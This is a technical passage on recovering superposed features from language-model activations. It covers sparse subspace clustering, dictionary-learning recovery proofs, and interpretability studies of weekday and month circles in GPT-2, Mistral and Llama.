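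The sum of the coefficients on the correct links depends on how densely the data cover {A, B}. Suppose two other points in {A, B} have both their directions turned by an angle θ from the target's, one point forwards and the other backwards. The target is then their sum divided by 2 cos θ, so the coefficients add up to 1/cos θ. At 20 degrees the total is 1.06, well below the wrong link's total of 2. At 75 degrees it is 3.9, so the wrong link has the smaller total. Combinations can also mix correct and wrong links, so a small total for the correct links makes wrong links less likely but doesn't rule them out.

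Elhamifar and Vidal studied the effect of sampling density in a simulation with three disjoint four-dimensional subspaces in 50 dimensions, arranged so that every point could also be written as a linear combination of points from the other two subspaces. They varied the smallest angle between neighbouring subspaces from 6 to 60 degrees and the number of points per subspace from 5 to 128, with 100 random trials for each setting. Errors were large when either quantity was small and fell to zero when both were large enough. At small angles, adding points made the final clustering worse because the number of wrong edges grew. In the second example, the smallest angle between {A, B} and {A, C} is zero, which is outside the range they tested.

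*A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2011) proves that sparse subspace clustering can separate subspaces that intersect, and so have a smallest angle of zero, if their overall overlap is small and each has enough well-spread points. But {A, B} and {A, C} share half their dimensions. Their overlap, on the measure used in the proof, is 0.71 of the maximum, and the theorem would require roughly 0.01 for subspaces this small. The six clusters may still be recoverable, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

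### When active sets outnumber samples

With only six active sets, an analyst can collect as many points as needed from each. In a language model this soon becomes impossible. In the earlier example of 4,096 six-dimensional groups and 300 million tokens, if three groups are active in each token and all active sets are equally likely, about 97% of the tokens would have an active set that no other token shares. Self-expression within the correct subspace would need 18 other tokens with the same set.

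In real text, common active sets will recur. But at s = 20, again with equal probabilities, almost no two tokens would share a whole active set, though about 9% of all pairs would share at least one group. A typical token would therefore share part of its active set with about 28 million others.

The self-expression equation still has solutions here, because 768 tokens in general position span a 768-dimensional space. But the coefficients no longer identify tokens from the same subspace. They connect tokens that share some groups, or whose contributions happen to combine in the right way. Spectral clustering then divides the resulting graph into however many clusters the user requests. Elhamifar and Vidal note that the number of separate pieces of the graph gives the number of subspaces only if no edges connect different subspaces.

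Distances don't help k-means much in this regime either. If each token has 20 orthogonal contributions of length 1, the squared distance between two tokens with no group in common is 40. If they share one group, with the same value in both, it is 38. Two mentions of Tuesday would be only slightly closer than two unrelated tokens, unless the weekday contribution were much longer than the others or the tokens shared other features.

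### Four errors that need separate remedies

The partition into "Tuesday in January", "Tuesday in February" and so on is a correct clustering, and so is the partition into six pairs of planes. The analyst is wrong only to treat each combination as a feature. One warning sign is that the clusters' subspaces share whole planes, or that the differences between cluster centres repeat. For example, the step from January to February is the same vector for every weekday.

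An analyst can also mistake a dominant group for the only one, as with the seven weekday clusters. To check for other groups, the analyst can subtract each point's cluster centre and examine what remains. In this case, the subtraction removes the weekday and leaves a variance of 5, of which the month accounts for 4. *Automatic Parameter Selection for Non-Redundant Clustering* (Leiber, Mautz and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier methods that look for several groupings in a similar way, by alternating k-means with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. This works well when the groups are orthogonal, but in superposition, removing one group also removes small parts of others.

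The same partition can split one group across many clusters. Plane A occurs in three of the six pairs, so an analyst who studies A in one cluster sees only a third of the points where it is active. Each month occurs in seven of the 84 weekday-and-month clusters. With 4,096 groups and three active at a time, each group would be spread over about 8.4 million active sets. Pooling the clusters that share a group would help, but the analyst would first have to recognise the group in each one. Points from a single subspace can also be split up. Elhamifar and Vidal cite a proof that, in four or more dimensions, such points can form several separate pieces of the graph if they are unusually distributed. They did not see this in their experiments, and they propose an extra penalty term that makes it less likely.

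Links through a shared group can also merge clusters that should be separate. Points in {A, B} can link to points in {A, C}, and those to points in {C, D}, so a chain of links can join points that have no group in common. The dimension of the resulting cluster reveals the error, because a cluster that merges {A, B} and {A, C} spans six dimensions instead of four, and one that merges all six pairs spans all eight.

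Changing the number of clusters, K, usually replaces one of these errors with another, and each point still gets only one label. When K is small, clusters tend to follow the dominant groups or merge several groups. As K grows, more clusters correspond to combinations of groups, and each group is spread over more clusters.

### Published simulations

The closest published counterparts to the first example come from research on non-redundant clustering, which looks for several independent groupings of the same data. *Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings* (2019) joined four smaller data sets into 800 points with eight coordinates each, after shuffling the order of the points in each data set so that a point's cluster in one was unrelated to its cluster in another. Its method separated the subspaces, then clustered the points within each. It recovered three of the four groupings correctly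 and the other approximately.

Leiber and colleagues report numbers for several methods of this kind. In one of their data sets, 10,000 small images show one of six letters in one of three colours, with one of four corners marked. They scored each grouping by normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the clusters match the true labels exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated. Their own method, AutoNR, scored 1 on all three features. The rival methods did well on one feature and usually worse on others:

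| Method | Letter | Colour | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NrDipmeans | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ISAAC | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| MISC | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| FOSSCLU | 0.82 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

These methods are designed to look for hidden structure that plain k-means ignores, so their weaker scores suggest that a dominant grouping can obscure others even when the search allows for them. AutoNR itself returned combinations instead of features on another data set, 288 photographs of objects that vary in shape and colour. Its four clusters were "red box", "green box", "red ball" and "green ball", rather than one grouping by shape and another by colour. AutoNR chooses the model that describes the data in the fewest bits, and two groupings would have taken more. Two shapes and two colours give four combinations and also four separate values, so separating the features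 saves few bits. Weekdays and months have 19 separate values but 84 combinations, so separating them saves many more.

The nearest counterpart to the second example is a simulation in *Subspace clustering without knowing the number of clusters* (2019). Menon, M and Kalyani took 100 basis vectors of a 100-dimensional space and formed 12, 16 or 20 subspaces, each from ten of the vectors chosen at random, so some subspaces shared basis vectors. In the sum model's terms, each vector is a one-dimensional group and each subspace corresponds to an active set with s = 10. The table gives the fraction of points that several methods placed in the wrong cluster, averaged over 50 trials.

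| Method | 12 active sets | 16 active sets | 20 active sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and colleagues' method | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse subspace clustering | 0.078 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Low-rank representation | 0.319 | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| Agglomerative lossy compression | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.950 |

Sparse subspace clustering thus worked well even with shared basis vectors. At least some of its remaining errors probably came from a separate step that estimated the number of clusters and occasionally gave far too many. Agglomerative lossy compression, which merges clusters as long as doing so shortens a coded description of the data, put all the points in one cluster. With the same setting for the permitted distortion, it had separated subspaces perfectly in the tests without deliberately shared vectors.

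These results contradict a claim in *Scalable Bottom-up Subspace Clustering using FP-Trees for High Dimensional Data* (2018) that sparse subspace clustering can find clusters only in disjoint subspaces. Because of this supposed limitation, the study left sparse subspace clustering out of the comparison when it tested its own method on two clusters whose four-dimensional subspaces shared three coordinates.

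But Menon and colleagues' test was easy. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten vectors out of 100, and the data contained at most 20 of these active sets. If the data sets had 1,000 points, as in their other tests of subspaces, each active set had at least 50 points. Two active sets shared only one of their ten vectors on average, while most pairs in the second example shared half their dimensions. The coordinates were all positive, so points with the same active set pointed in similar directions. With orthonormal basis vectors, the typical cosine between two points would be about 0.75 if they had the same active set and below 0.1 if they had different ones. A method could also get a perfect score by identifying the active sets without finding the 100 vectors that made them up.

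Neither kind of simulation involves superposition, because the groups fit into the space without interfering. A brief search found no published test of k-means or sparse subspace clustering on sums of more features than the space has dimensions. *SplInterp* (2025) compares k-means with sparse autoencoders, but on 100 points from three ordinary clusters in a plane.

Simulations with superposed features have tested sparse autoencoders rather than clustering. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) generated sums of points on curved shapes, including circles and spheres. There were 48 shapes, each in its own randomly oriented subspace. These data are close to the sum model with multi-dimensional groups and would suit a direct test of clustering. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample.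 Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, although their dictionaries had the correct size and their target sparsity matched the data. A fourth type recovered nearly all of the directions in one version of the data.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of such tests, reports a similar gap when a few features are active much more often than the rest. Autoencoders explained up to 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the feature directions, nearly all of them for the most frequent features. So a model that allows several features to be active at once can fit the data well and still miss most of the features that generated it, much as k-means does when it returns only the weekdays.

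## Recovery proofs: overlapping clusters and intersecting subspaces

A clustering method can recover the groups of a sum if it lets each point belong to several clusters, or if it uses clusters only as a step towards finding the groups. Proofs for both approaches, under assumptions about how the data arise, come from research on dictionary learning. Dictionary learning is the problem of finding an unknown list of directions, the dictionary, from points that are each a sum of a few of them. It corresponds to the sum model with one-dimensional groups. As before, s of the F groups are active in each point, and the space has n dimensions.

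Knowing the directions is often enough to work out which are active in each point, and knowing these active sets is enough to estimate the directions, but at the start neither is known. Practical algorithms usually start from a guess and alternate between improving the directions and the active sets. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, point out that guarantees for such algorithms are hard to prove because the first guess may be far from the truth. Clustering can avoid this circularity by finding the active sets, or their subspaces, before any direction is known.

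### Intersecting the subspaces of active sets

In the earlier example with four planes, a method that had found all six clusters could recover the planes by intersecting the clusters' subspaces in pairs. For example, the subspaces of {A, B} and {A, C} intersect in A. The same holds for single directions if any 2s of them are linearly independent, because the subspaces of two active sets then intersect only in the span of their shared directions.

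Finding the clusters first would require many points with the same active set. Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, avoid this requirement by estimating a separate subspace for each point. Their algorithm, SPORADIC, works as follows:

1. Choose a point yⱼ. Give every other point yᵢ the weight ⟨yᵢ, yⱼ⟩², the square of its inner product with yⱼ, and compute the weighted covariance, the average of ⟨yᵢ, yⱼ⟩² yᵢyᵢᵀ.
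2. Subtract the part of this matrix that is proportional to the ordinary covariance of the data. The s leading eigenvectors of the remainder span an estimate of the subspace of yⱼ's active set.
3. Do the same for other points and intersect the estimated subspaces in small batches. Whenever an intersection is one-dimensional, keep it as an estimated direction.
4. Project each estimated direction onto each point's subspace. If the projection is longer than ½, count the direction as active in that point.
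5. For each direction, collect all the points in which it is active and estimate it again from their covariance. Then work out the sign of its coefficient in each point, correct for the signs and average the points.

The weights work because points that share directions with yⱼ tend to have larger inner products with it. With 4,096 orthogonal directions, 20 active in each point, and coefficients of +1 or −1, the weighted variance along a direction active in yⱼ would be about 12 times the variance along an inactive one. Every point that shares even one direction with yⱼ contributes to this difference, so no other point needs to have the same active set. Step 4 produces overlapping clusters, one for each direction, and every point belongs to s of them.

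The size of the batches in step 3 depends on how much the active sets overlap. On average, q random active sets have s^q/F^(q−1) directions in common. With s = 20 active directions out of F = 4,096, two active sets share 0.1 directions on average, and when they share any, they share exactly one about 95% of the time, so pairs are enough. With s = 200, two active sets share about ten directions on average, but three share only about 0.5, so batches of three work better. The estimated subspaces contain errors and never intersect exactly, so the algorithm accepts a unit vector in one subspace if it is within a distance of ½ of the other.

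Novikov and White prove that SPORADIC succeeds in high enough dimensions if the active sets are uniformly random, the nonzero coefficients are symmetric around zero and bounded away from it, and the directions are spread out about as evenly as random ones. Given about n⁴ points, the number of active directions, s, can then be almost proportional to n, falling short by a factor of slightly more than log⁶ n. In simulations with twice as many directions as dimensions, the largest s at which the method succeeded grew in proportion to n when the number of points grew as n⁴. It grew more slowly with n³ or n² points.

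These guarantees do not apply at the scale of a language model. For n = 768, log⁶ n is about 86,000, so n/log⁶ n is less than one, and n⁴ is more than a thousand times the 300 million tokens of the earlier example. The bound on the probability of failure also contains the term 2N² exp(−s²/F), where N is the number of points. This term is small only when s² is well above F. With 20 active directions among 4,096, s² is only 400, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of points. The method may still work in such cases.

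### Linking points and finding overlapping clusters

Arora and colleagues use inner products more directly, linking two points whenever their inner product exceeds ½ in absolute value. If the coefficients are +1 or −1 and the directions are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of two points is near +1 or −1 when they share one direction and near zero when they share none. Two points that share two directions may not be linked, because the directions' contributions to the inner product can cancel.

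The links alone do not identify the clusters. In the three-dimensional example, "Tuesday" in the council report is linked to "Tuesday" in the recipe through the weekday and to "budget" through politics, but the recipe and "budget" have nothing in common. Arora and colleagues therefore take three points at a time and count their common neighbours, the points linked to all three. If the three share a direction, another point in which that direction is active will usually be linked to all of them. If they do not, the other point needs at least two active directions to be linked to all three, which is less likely.

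The proof gives a bound for each case. With 4,096 directions and ten active in each point, a new point is linked to all three points with a probability of at least 0.12% if the three share a direction. If they share none, the probability is at most 0.055%, even when every two of them have one direction in common. With 20 active directions, the lower bound becomes 0.24% and the upper bound 0.52%, so the bounds no longer separate the cases. The bounds are loose, so the test could still work, but it becomes less reliable with more active directions.

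The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Link every two points whose inner product exceeds ½ in absolute value.
2. Pick a linked pair u and v at random, and collect every point w for which u, v and w have at least Ns/(10F) common neighbours.
3. Repeat this for about F log² F pairs. Discard any set whose starting pair also lies in a strictly smaller set.
4. Estimate one direction from each remaining set, either as the direction of greatest variance or by averaging the points after correcting their signs.

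If u and v share exactly one direction, step 2 collects all the points in which that direction is active. If they share two, step 2 collects the points in which either is active, and step 3 discards this larger set because a pair that shares only one of the two directions gives a smaller set. As in SPORADIC, each point ends up in s clusters.

The main theorem allows s up to the order of F^(2/5), provided that s is also below a constant times 1/(μ log n), where μ is the coherence. Apart from the constant and the logarithm, this second limit matches the earlier condition for finding the active set when the groups are known. Comparing more than three points at a time raises the first limit towards √F, but requires more points and a longer running time. Arora and colleagues also prove that the method tolerates random noise. Without noise, further refinement quickly brings the directions to any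 desired accuracy.

Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli independently developed a similar algorithm in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013). For each pair of linked points, it takes the points linked to both and divides them into pairs. If more than 61/64 of these pairs are linked, it treats the whole set as sharing a single direction, which it estimates as the set's direction of greatest variance. The proof needs only about F log F points, whereas the clustering step of Arora and colleagues needs about (F/s)² log F. But the proof requires sparser data, with s at most on the order of the fourth root of n. Its formal conditions also limit s to a small constant times the cube root of F/1,536, and for 4,096 directions that cube root is only 1.4.

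Both proofs require that links seldom join unrelated points, and this condition fails at the scale of the earlier examples. Suppose there are 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 20 active in each point and coefficients of +1 or −1. The inner product of two points with no direction in common has a typical size of 20/√768 = 0.72, which is above the threshold, so nearly half of all such pairs would be linked. Since only about 9% of pairs share a direction, roughly six out of seven links would be wrong. Even with five active directions, nearly half the links would be wrong. SPORADIC uses the same inner products but averages over all the points instead of thresholding each pair separately, so it tolerates much more interference.

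### How many points determine the dictionary

A method can recover the true directions only if no other dictionary fits the data equally well. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves that about n log n points are enough to rule out alternatives when there are n directions in n dimensions and the coefficients are random and sparse. The result does not cover superposition, in which there are more directions than dimensions.

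*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) allows more directions than dimensions and does not require the active sets to be random. Each direction must be the only one common to all the active sets that contain it. For example, if 16 directions are arranged in a 4 × 4 grid and the only active sets are the four rows and four columns, each direction is the only one shared by its row and column, so eight active sets are enough to meet the condition.

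The theorem also requires more than (s − 1)·C(F, s) points from each active set, in general position. For the grid, this is 5,461 points per row or column, or 43,688 in total. In the noiseless case, the number comes from a counting argument. A rival dictionary of 16 directions has C(16, 4) = 1,820 possible active sets of size four. If it describes all 5,461 points from one row, at least four of those points must share an active set in the rival dictionary. Those four points span the row's whole subspace, so the active set they share must span it too. Once the subspaces of the rows and columns are fixed, their intersections determine the 16 directions, as in the method of intersecting subspaces.

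Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the result is stable, meaning that small errors in the data cause only proportionally small errors in the directions. Part of the result still holds if the analyst assumes too large a dictionary. If someone fitted 19 directions to the grid data, at least 13 of the original 16 would still be among them, given enough points. But the theorem does not provide an efficient way to find the dictionary, and the number of points it assumes soon becomes impossibly large. For 20 active directions out of 4,096, it assumes about 10⁵⁵ points from each active set. That many points are sufficient but not necessary, since the recovery theorems for random active sets need far fewer.

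The table compares the conditions. It leaves out constants, and logarithms except in the limit for SPORADIC.

| Result | Limit on s | Points needed | Active sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, three-point test | F^(2/5) and 1/μ | (F/s)² + Fs² | random, with limited correlation |
| Agarwal and colleagues | n^(1/4) and F^(1/4) | F | uniformly random |
| Novikov and White | n/log⁶ n | n⁴ at the limit | uniformly random |
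| Garfinkle and Hillar (uniqueness only) | any 2s directions independent | more than (s − 1)·C(F, s) per active set | must single out every direction |

### Groups with more than one dimension

All these theorems are about single directions. They still do not apply if a plane is treated as two directions, because every active set that contains one also contains the other, which violates the condition of Garfinkle and Hillar. The condition rightly excludes this case, since the data can determine the weekday plane but not a particular pair of directions in it.

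Intersecting subspaces would still find the plane, but SPORADIC would reject it because the intersection has two dimensions. If all groups were known to have d dimensions, an analyst could change the rule to keep d-dimensional intersections. The link test needs a larger change. For weekdays on a circle of radius 1, two mentions of Monday contribute 1 to the inner product, but a Monday and a Wednesday contribute only −0.22. The test would not link Monday and Wednesday, even though the weekday group is active in both points. Monday and Thursday, at −0.90, would be linked. Common neighbours could reconnect the whole week, and the analyst could then estimate the plane from the two directions of greatest variance. The proofs would have to cover these changes.

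Wimalajeewa and colleagues studied how many noisy measurements are needed to identify the active groups by choosing the best fit among all C(F, s) candidate sets. The number of measurements must exceed the total dimension of the active groups, and they found that knowing the groups in advance reduces the required excess by a factor of about d. Their analysis does not cover learning the groups.

### Random active sets and the features of language models

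The assumption that active sets are random is the hardest to reconcile with language. Features differ greatly in how often they occur, and many occur together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. A model should be able to detect that the text is about tennis, mentions both players and describes an event in England. A feature for Djokovic will rarely be active without the one for tennis.

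A single very common feature can defeat the three-point test. Suppose 90% of tokens activate a feature for English text, and each token activates ten of 4,096 directions. Take two English tokens and a third that is not English, with no feature common to all three. A new token has a 90% chance of being linked to the first two through English, and about a 2.4% chance of being linked to the third through one of its ten features. It is linked to all three about 2.2% of the time, around nine times as often as if they shared one rare feature, so the test would put the three tokens in one cluster. Intersecting subspaces would be affected less, provided the subspaces could still be estimated. Among pairs of tokens that share a rare feature, 81% also share the English feature, but the other 19% could still isolate the rare one.

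A second theorem by Arora and colleagues allows correlated active sets and coefficients with a nonzero mean, but the correlations must be weak. Suppose 1% of tokens concern tennis, and a tenth of those also activate a feature for Djokovic, which is never active on other tokens. The two features then occur together 100 times as often as they would by chance. For n = 768, correlations this strong would reduce the theorem's limit on s to less than one. Novikov and White leave active sets that are not uniformly random to future work.

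If Djokovic never occurs without tennis, intersecting subspaces cannot isolate his direction. Every active set that contains Djokovic also contains tennis, so the smallest possible intersection is the plane that the two directions span. An analyst could still recover the tennis direction from texts about other players, but would need a further assumption to determine which other direction in the plane is Djokovic's.

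Peng and colleagues supply such an assumption by looking for dictionaries that describe the activations with few features. Their first theorem requires every combination of s features to occur, with sufficiently varied strengths. Any rival dictionary that describes the activations exactly must then use at least as many features per input. If it has fewer features in total, it must use at least twice as many on some inputs. Real text is unlikely to contain every combination. A later theorem allows hierarchies in which a broad feature, such as tennis, is active whenever a narrower one, such as Djokovic, is active. Under its assumptions, dictionaries whose error is close to the minimum recover the most common features first, and sufficiently large ones recover both the broad and the narrow features. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a dictionary.

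Peng and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory on sparse autoencoders trained on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to about 131,000 entries. They would expect this if the activations were built from a fixed set of features, but it does not prove that such a set exists, because the true features are unknown and the test only compared learned dictionaries with each other.

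The assumptions about coefficients are also doubtful for language models, though easier to relax. The proofs for clustering and for SPORADIC require every active feature to have a strength above some fixed minimum, but a feature such as the political content of a text can be arbitrarily weak. If two tokens both have a strength of 0.6 on a feature, the feature adds only 0.36 to their inner product, which is too little to link them by itself. Feature strengths in sparse autoencoders are also usually positive rather than symmetric around zero. Novikov and White suggest subtracting one point from another, which makes the coefficients symmetric but can double the number of active directions.

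## Observations on selected tokens in trained language models

Researchers who look for subspaces in trained language models often choose a feature in advance. They collect activations only at tokens that express it, such as the names of weekdays, and look for a simple shape in those activations. The circles and curves they have found are some of the best evidence that groups with more than one dimension exist. But selecting tokens this way can make a sum of many groups look like a single subspace.

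### Why a selected subset can look like one subspace

Suppose every token in the subset names a weekday. Write its activation as x = w + r, where w is the contribution of the weekday group and r is the sum of everything else, including the noise. The covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction, is then

Cov(x) = Cov(w) + Cov(r) + [Cov(w, r) + Cov(r, w)].

The terms in brackets are the cross terms. They are zero if the rest of the activation is uncorrelated with the weekday.

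Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the eigenvectors of Cov(x) and orders them by variance. Analysts usually plot the first few. Suppose the cross terms are zero and r varies only in directions perpendicular to the weekday plane. Then the first two components span that plane if the variance in every direction within the plane is larger than the variance of r in any direction.

This condition is about the variance in each direction, not the total variance. A weekday circle of radius 1 has a variance of 0.5 in each of its two directions. If r has a total variance of 25 spread evenly over 114 dimensions, for example from 19 other groups of six dimensions each, its variance in any direction is only 0.22. PCA then puts the weekday circle first, even though the circle accounts for 4% of the total variance. If the same variance were spread evenly over ten dimensions, the circle would appear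 in components 11 and 12, where few analysts would look.

Even when such a plot shows a clean circle, k-means may fail to recover the weekdays from the same activations, because the other groups still dominate the distances between tokens.

Nonzero cross terms can distort the shape. Suppose a leisure group adds a vector of length 2, perpendicular to the weekday plane, only on Saturdays and Sundays. Even with no other variation, the first principal component would mix the leisure direction with a direction in the weekday plane, and about 65% of its squared length would lie in the leisure direction. The seven days would still form a loop in calendar order, but it would be stretched towards the weekend, and an analyst could easily mistake the two groups for one.

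### Four ways to reduce the other groups' variation

Selecting tokens holds constant only what the chosen tokens have in common. Weekday names all have a similar grammatical role, for example, but the topic, style and length of the surrounding texts still differ.

Holding the sentence fixed removes much more variation. In the language models discussed here, an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. If an analyst ends "The meeting is on" with each weekday, everything that comes from the earlier words alone stays constant. This approximates the earlier case in which all groups but one are constant, though other properties of the day names, such as how common they are, still vary.

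With several sentences, an analyst can subtract each sentence's mean. Let xₛᵥ be the activation for weekday v in sentence s, and split it into a weekday part wᵥ, a sentence part cₛ and a remainder eₛᵥ that depends on both. Subtracting the average over the seven days within each sentence gives

xₛᵥ − x̄ₛ = (wᵥ − w̄) + (eₛᵥ − ēₛ).

The sentence part disappears, however large it was. The result looks the same whether the sentences differed slightly or enormously.

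The fourth operation averages the activations for each weekday over many texts and plots only the seven averages. Averaging 100 independent contexts reduces the variance of the other groups from 25 to 0.25, so the weekday's share of the variance rises from 4% to 80%, although the individual activations are unchanged. Averaging does not remove anything that correlates with the weekday. In the leisure example, Saturday and Sunday would keep their extra vector of length 2 however many contexts were averaged.

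The first two operations only select which activations to plot. Subtracting a mean and averaging replace those activations with new vectors that the network never computed.

### Circles from clustered dictionary directions

Engels and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to decompose activations into sums of dictionary directions, then clustered those directions rather than the activations.

Engels and colleagues expected a multi-dimensional feature to appear as a cluster of SAE directions. An SAE generally needs both of two perpendicular directions at once to rebuild points on a circle, and the sparsity penalty discourages this. Training is therefore likely to produce many directions spread around the plane, each covering a short stretch of the circle, with high cosine similarity between neighbouring directions. When the researchers trained an SAE with ten latents on a single artificial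 circle, its directions spread out in this way.

Their method has three steps:

1. Group the dictionary directions by their cosines with each other.
2. Run the SAE on many activations and, for one cluster C, rebuild each activation from the latents in C alone, as the sum of aⱼdⱼ over j in C. Leave out activations for which no latent in C is active.
3. Project the rebuilt vectors onto their principal components and look for shapes that do not split into simpler features.

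Under the sum model, the rebuilt vector estimates one group's contribution, Vᵢzᵢ. One activation can yield a vector for each of several clusters, so "Tuesday" in a council report could appear in both the weekday plot and a plot for politics.

Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of the small version of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters, and inspected about half of the clusters by hand. Spectral clustering was difficult for the SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B, which had 65,536 directions, so they instead linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected piece as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting clusters.

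A threshold of 0.5 can group a circle of directions into one cluster, even though directions on opposite sides point away from each other. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane each have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours, which is above the threshold, so they link into a chain. Low thresholds merged all the directions into one cluster, and high ones put each direction in its own cluster. The weekday cluster appeared in a fairly stable range between the two.

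In GPT-2, the method found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, it found circles for days and months, with "winter" tokens between December and January. The circles usually appear in the second and third components, because the first measures how strongly the feature is active. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone.

The order of the points is strong evidence that these are calendar features. Seven points placed at random around a centre would be in calendar order, in either direction, with a probability of 1 in 360. For twelve months, the probability is about 1 in 20 million.

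Engels and colleagues turned their definition of a reducible feature into two measures to test whether a feature can be split. The separability index is the minimum estimated mutual information between the two coordinates across 1,000 rotations of the plane. A value near zero means some rotation makes the coordinates nearly independent. The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fit inside a thin straight band, with a half-width of one tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from its centre line. When this value is high, one coordinate is constant for many points, which suggests two features that never occur together.

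An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues combined the two measures into one score and ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by it. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, with clusters that had no obvious meaning ranked above them. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether they had failed to interpret these clusters, whether most irreducible features have more than two dimensions, or whether few irreducible features exist.

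They also tested the method on artificial ten-dimensional data with one circle in each of two perpendicular planes, and it recovered both circles almost exactly. But each point lay on only one of the circles, so the data came from the single-subspace model. Sparse subspace clustering could have separated planes this distinct without an SAE. The test shows that clustering the directions works once an SAE has found them, but not that an SAE can separate circles that are active together.

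### Interventions on calendar arithmetic

A circle might be present in the activations without affecting what a model predicts. To check, Engels and colleagues asked models 49 questions about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months, such as "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
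| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing at random would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. GPT-2 was therefore no better than chance, even though it has both circles.

For the other two models, the researchers intervened on the activation at the starting day or month. They reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. The reduction limits overfitting, because in six or more dimensions a linear map with an offset can send seven points in general position to any seven targets, including points on a perfect circle. They then replaced the position on the circle with that of another day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all questions.

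They measured the effect as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, where a logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token. Across 294 interventions on weekdays and 1,584 on months, changing the circle in early layers had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day or month. In Mistral 7B, they also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that the predicted weekday depended on the point's angle.

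Intervening in the plane identified from the SAE clusters also shifted the model's answers. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the questions. A more negative number means a stronger shift to the new answer. In layer 6, the SAE plane gave −2.32, but the circle fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect, at 0.03. The circle may have depended on details of the 49 questions in layer 8, whereas the SAE was trained on more than a billion tokens of varied text.

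These results show that the circle affects the answer and is enough when the rest of the activation is held at its average. They do not rule out that something else was also active. In "Two days from Monday", the activation at "Monday" already varies with the number of days, and Engels and colleagues attribute much of the straight-line structure in their plots to that number.

The answer to the question is a clearer example of a hidden group. The model must represent it at the last token before its reply, but the first two principal components there showed no circle. Engels and colleagues used linear regression to subtract everything that the starting day or the number of days could explain on its own. In layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the remainder formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. The circle had not appeared in the first two components because the starting day and the number of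 days dominated the covariance.

The subtraction worked well because the 49 questions paired every day of the week with every number of days from one to seven. This made the answer uncorrelated with either the day or the number of days alone, so removing those two quantities left the answer's circle intact. In ordinary text, the answer may be correlated with them, and subtracting them might then distort the circle.

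Later work complicates the account of how models calculate with months. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, building on earlier evidence that the model treats June as 6 and adds numbers in planes with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. In the plane with period 5, for example, 3 and 8 have the same position. None of these periods is 12, the period of a circle of months.

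Todd and colleagues worked with eight planes at the final token of each question, four for the starting month and four for the number of months to add, so one activation carries several groups at once. They trained the model to bring the averages in these planes closer to perfect circles, without training it on the answers. Its accuracy on 1,074 questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when they copied only the improved coordinates in these planes into the original model, its accuracy reached just 37.3%, so the improvement also depended on changes the training had made outside the planes.

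This result means that a month circle can have a causal effect without being the shape in which the model does the addition. It does not refute the month circle at the starting month, since Todd and colleagues looked at a different token, a later version of Llama and questions involving up to 95 months.

### Rings in raw activations

Dalili and Mahdavi, who mainly propose an autoencoder built from subspaces, also plotted activations from layer 8 of Mistral 7B without an autoencoder. They put the names of days and months into carrier sentences, which stay the same except for one word, and centred the activations within each carrier sentence. Under PCA, the weekdays formed one ring and the months another. Moving an activation around its ring changed the model's probabilities for day or month names.

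These plots confirm that the rings are not an artefact of training an SAE. They cannot show how much the sentences contributed, because centring removes that contribution.

Results from the same work give a rough idea of how much selection simplifies the data. In layer 7 of GPT-2, 14 principal components explained 90% of the variance on controlled prompts with words for times and dates, and 33 did so on prompts with place names. On ordinary web text, 256 components explained only 74.5% of the variance in held-out activations. A ring needs only two components, so the activations from the controlled prompts also varied in other ways.

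### The character-count curve

The most detailed study of such a shape relies heavily on averaging. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters since the last line break.

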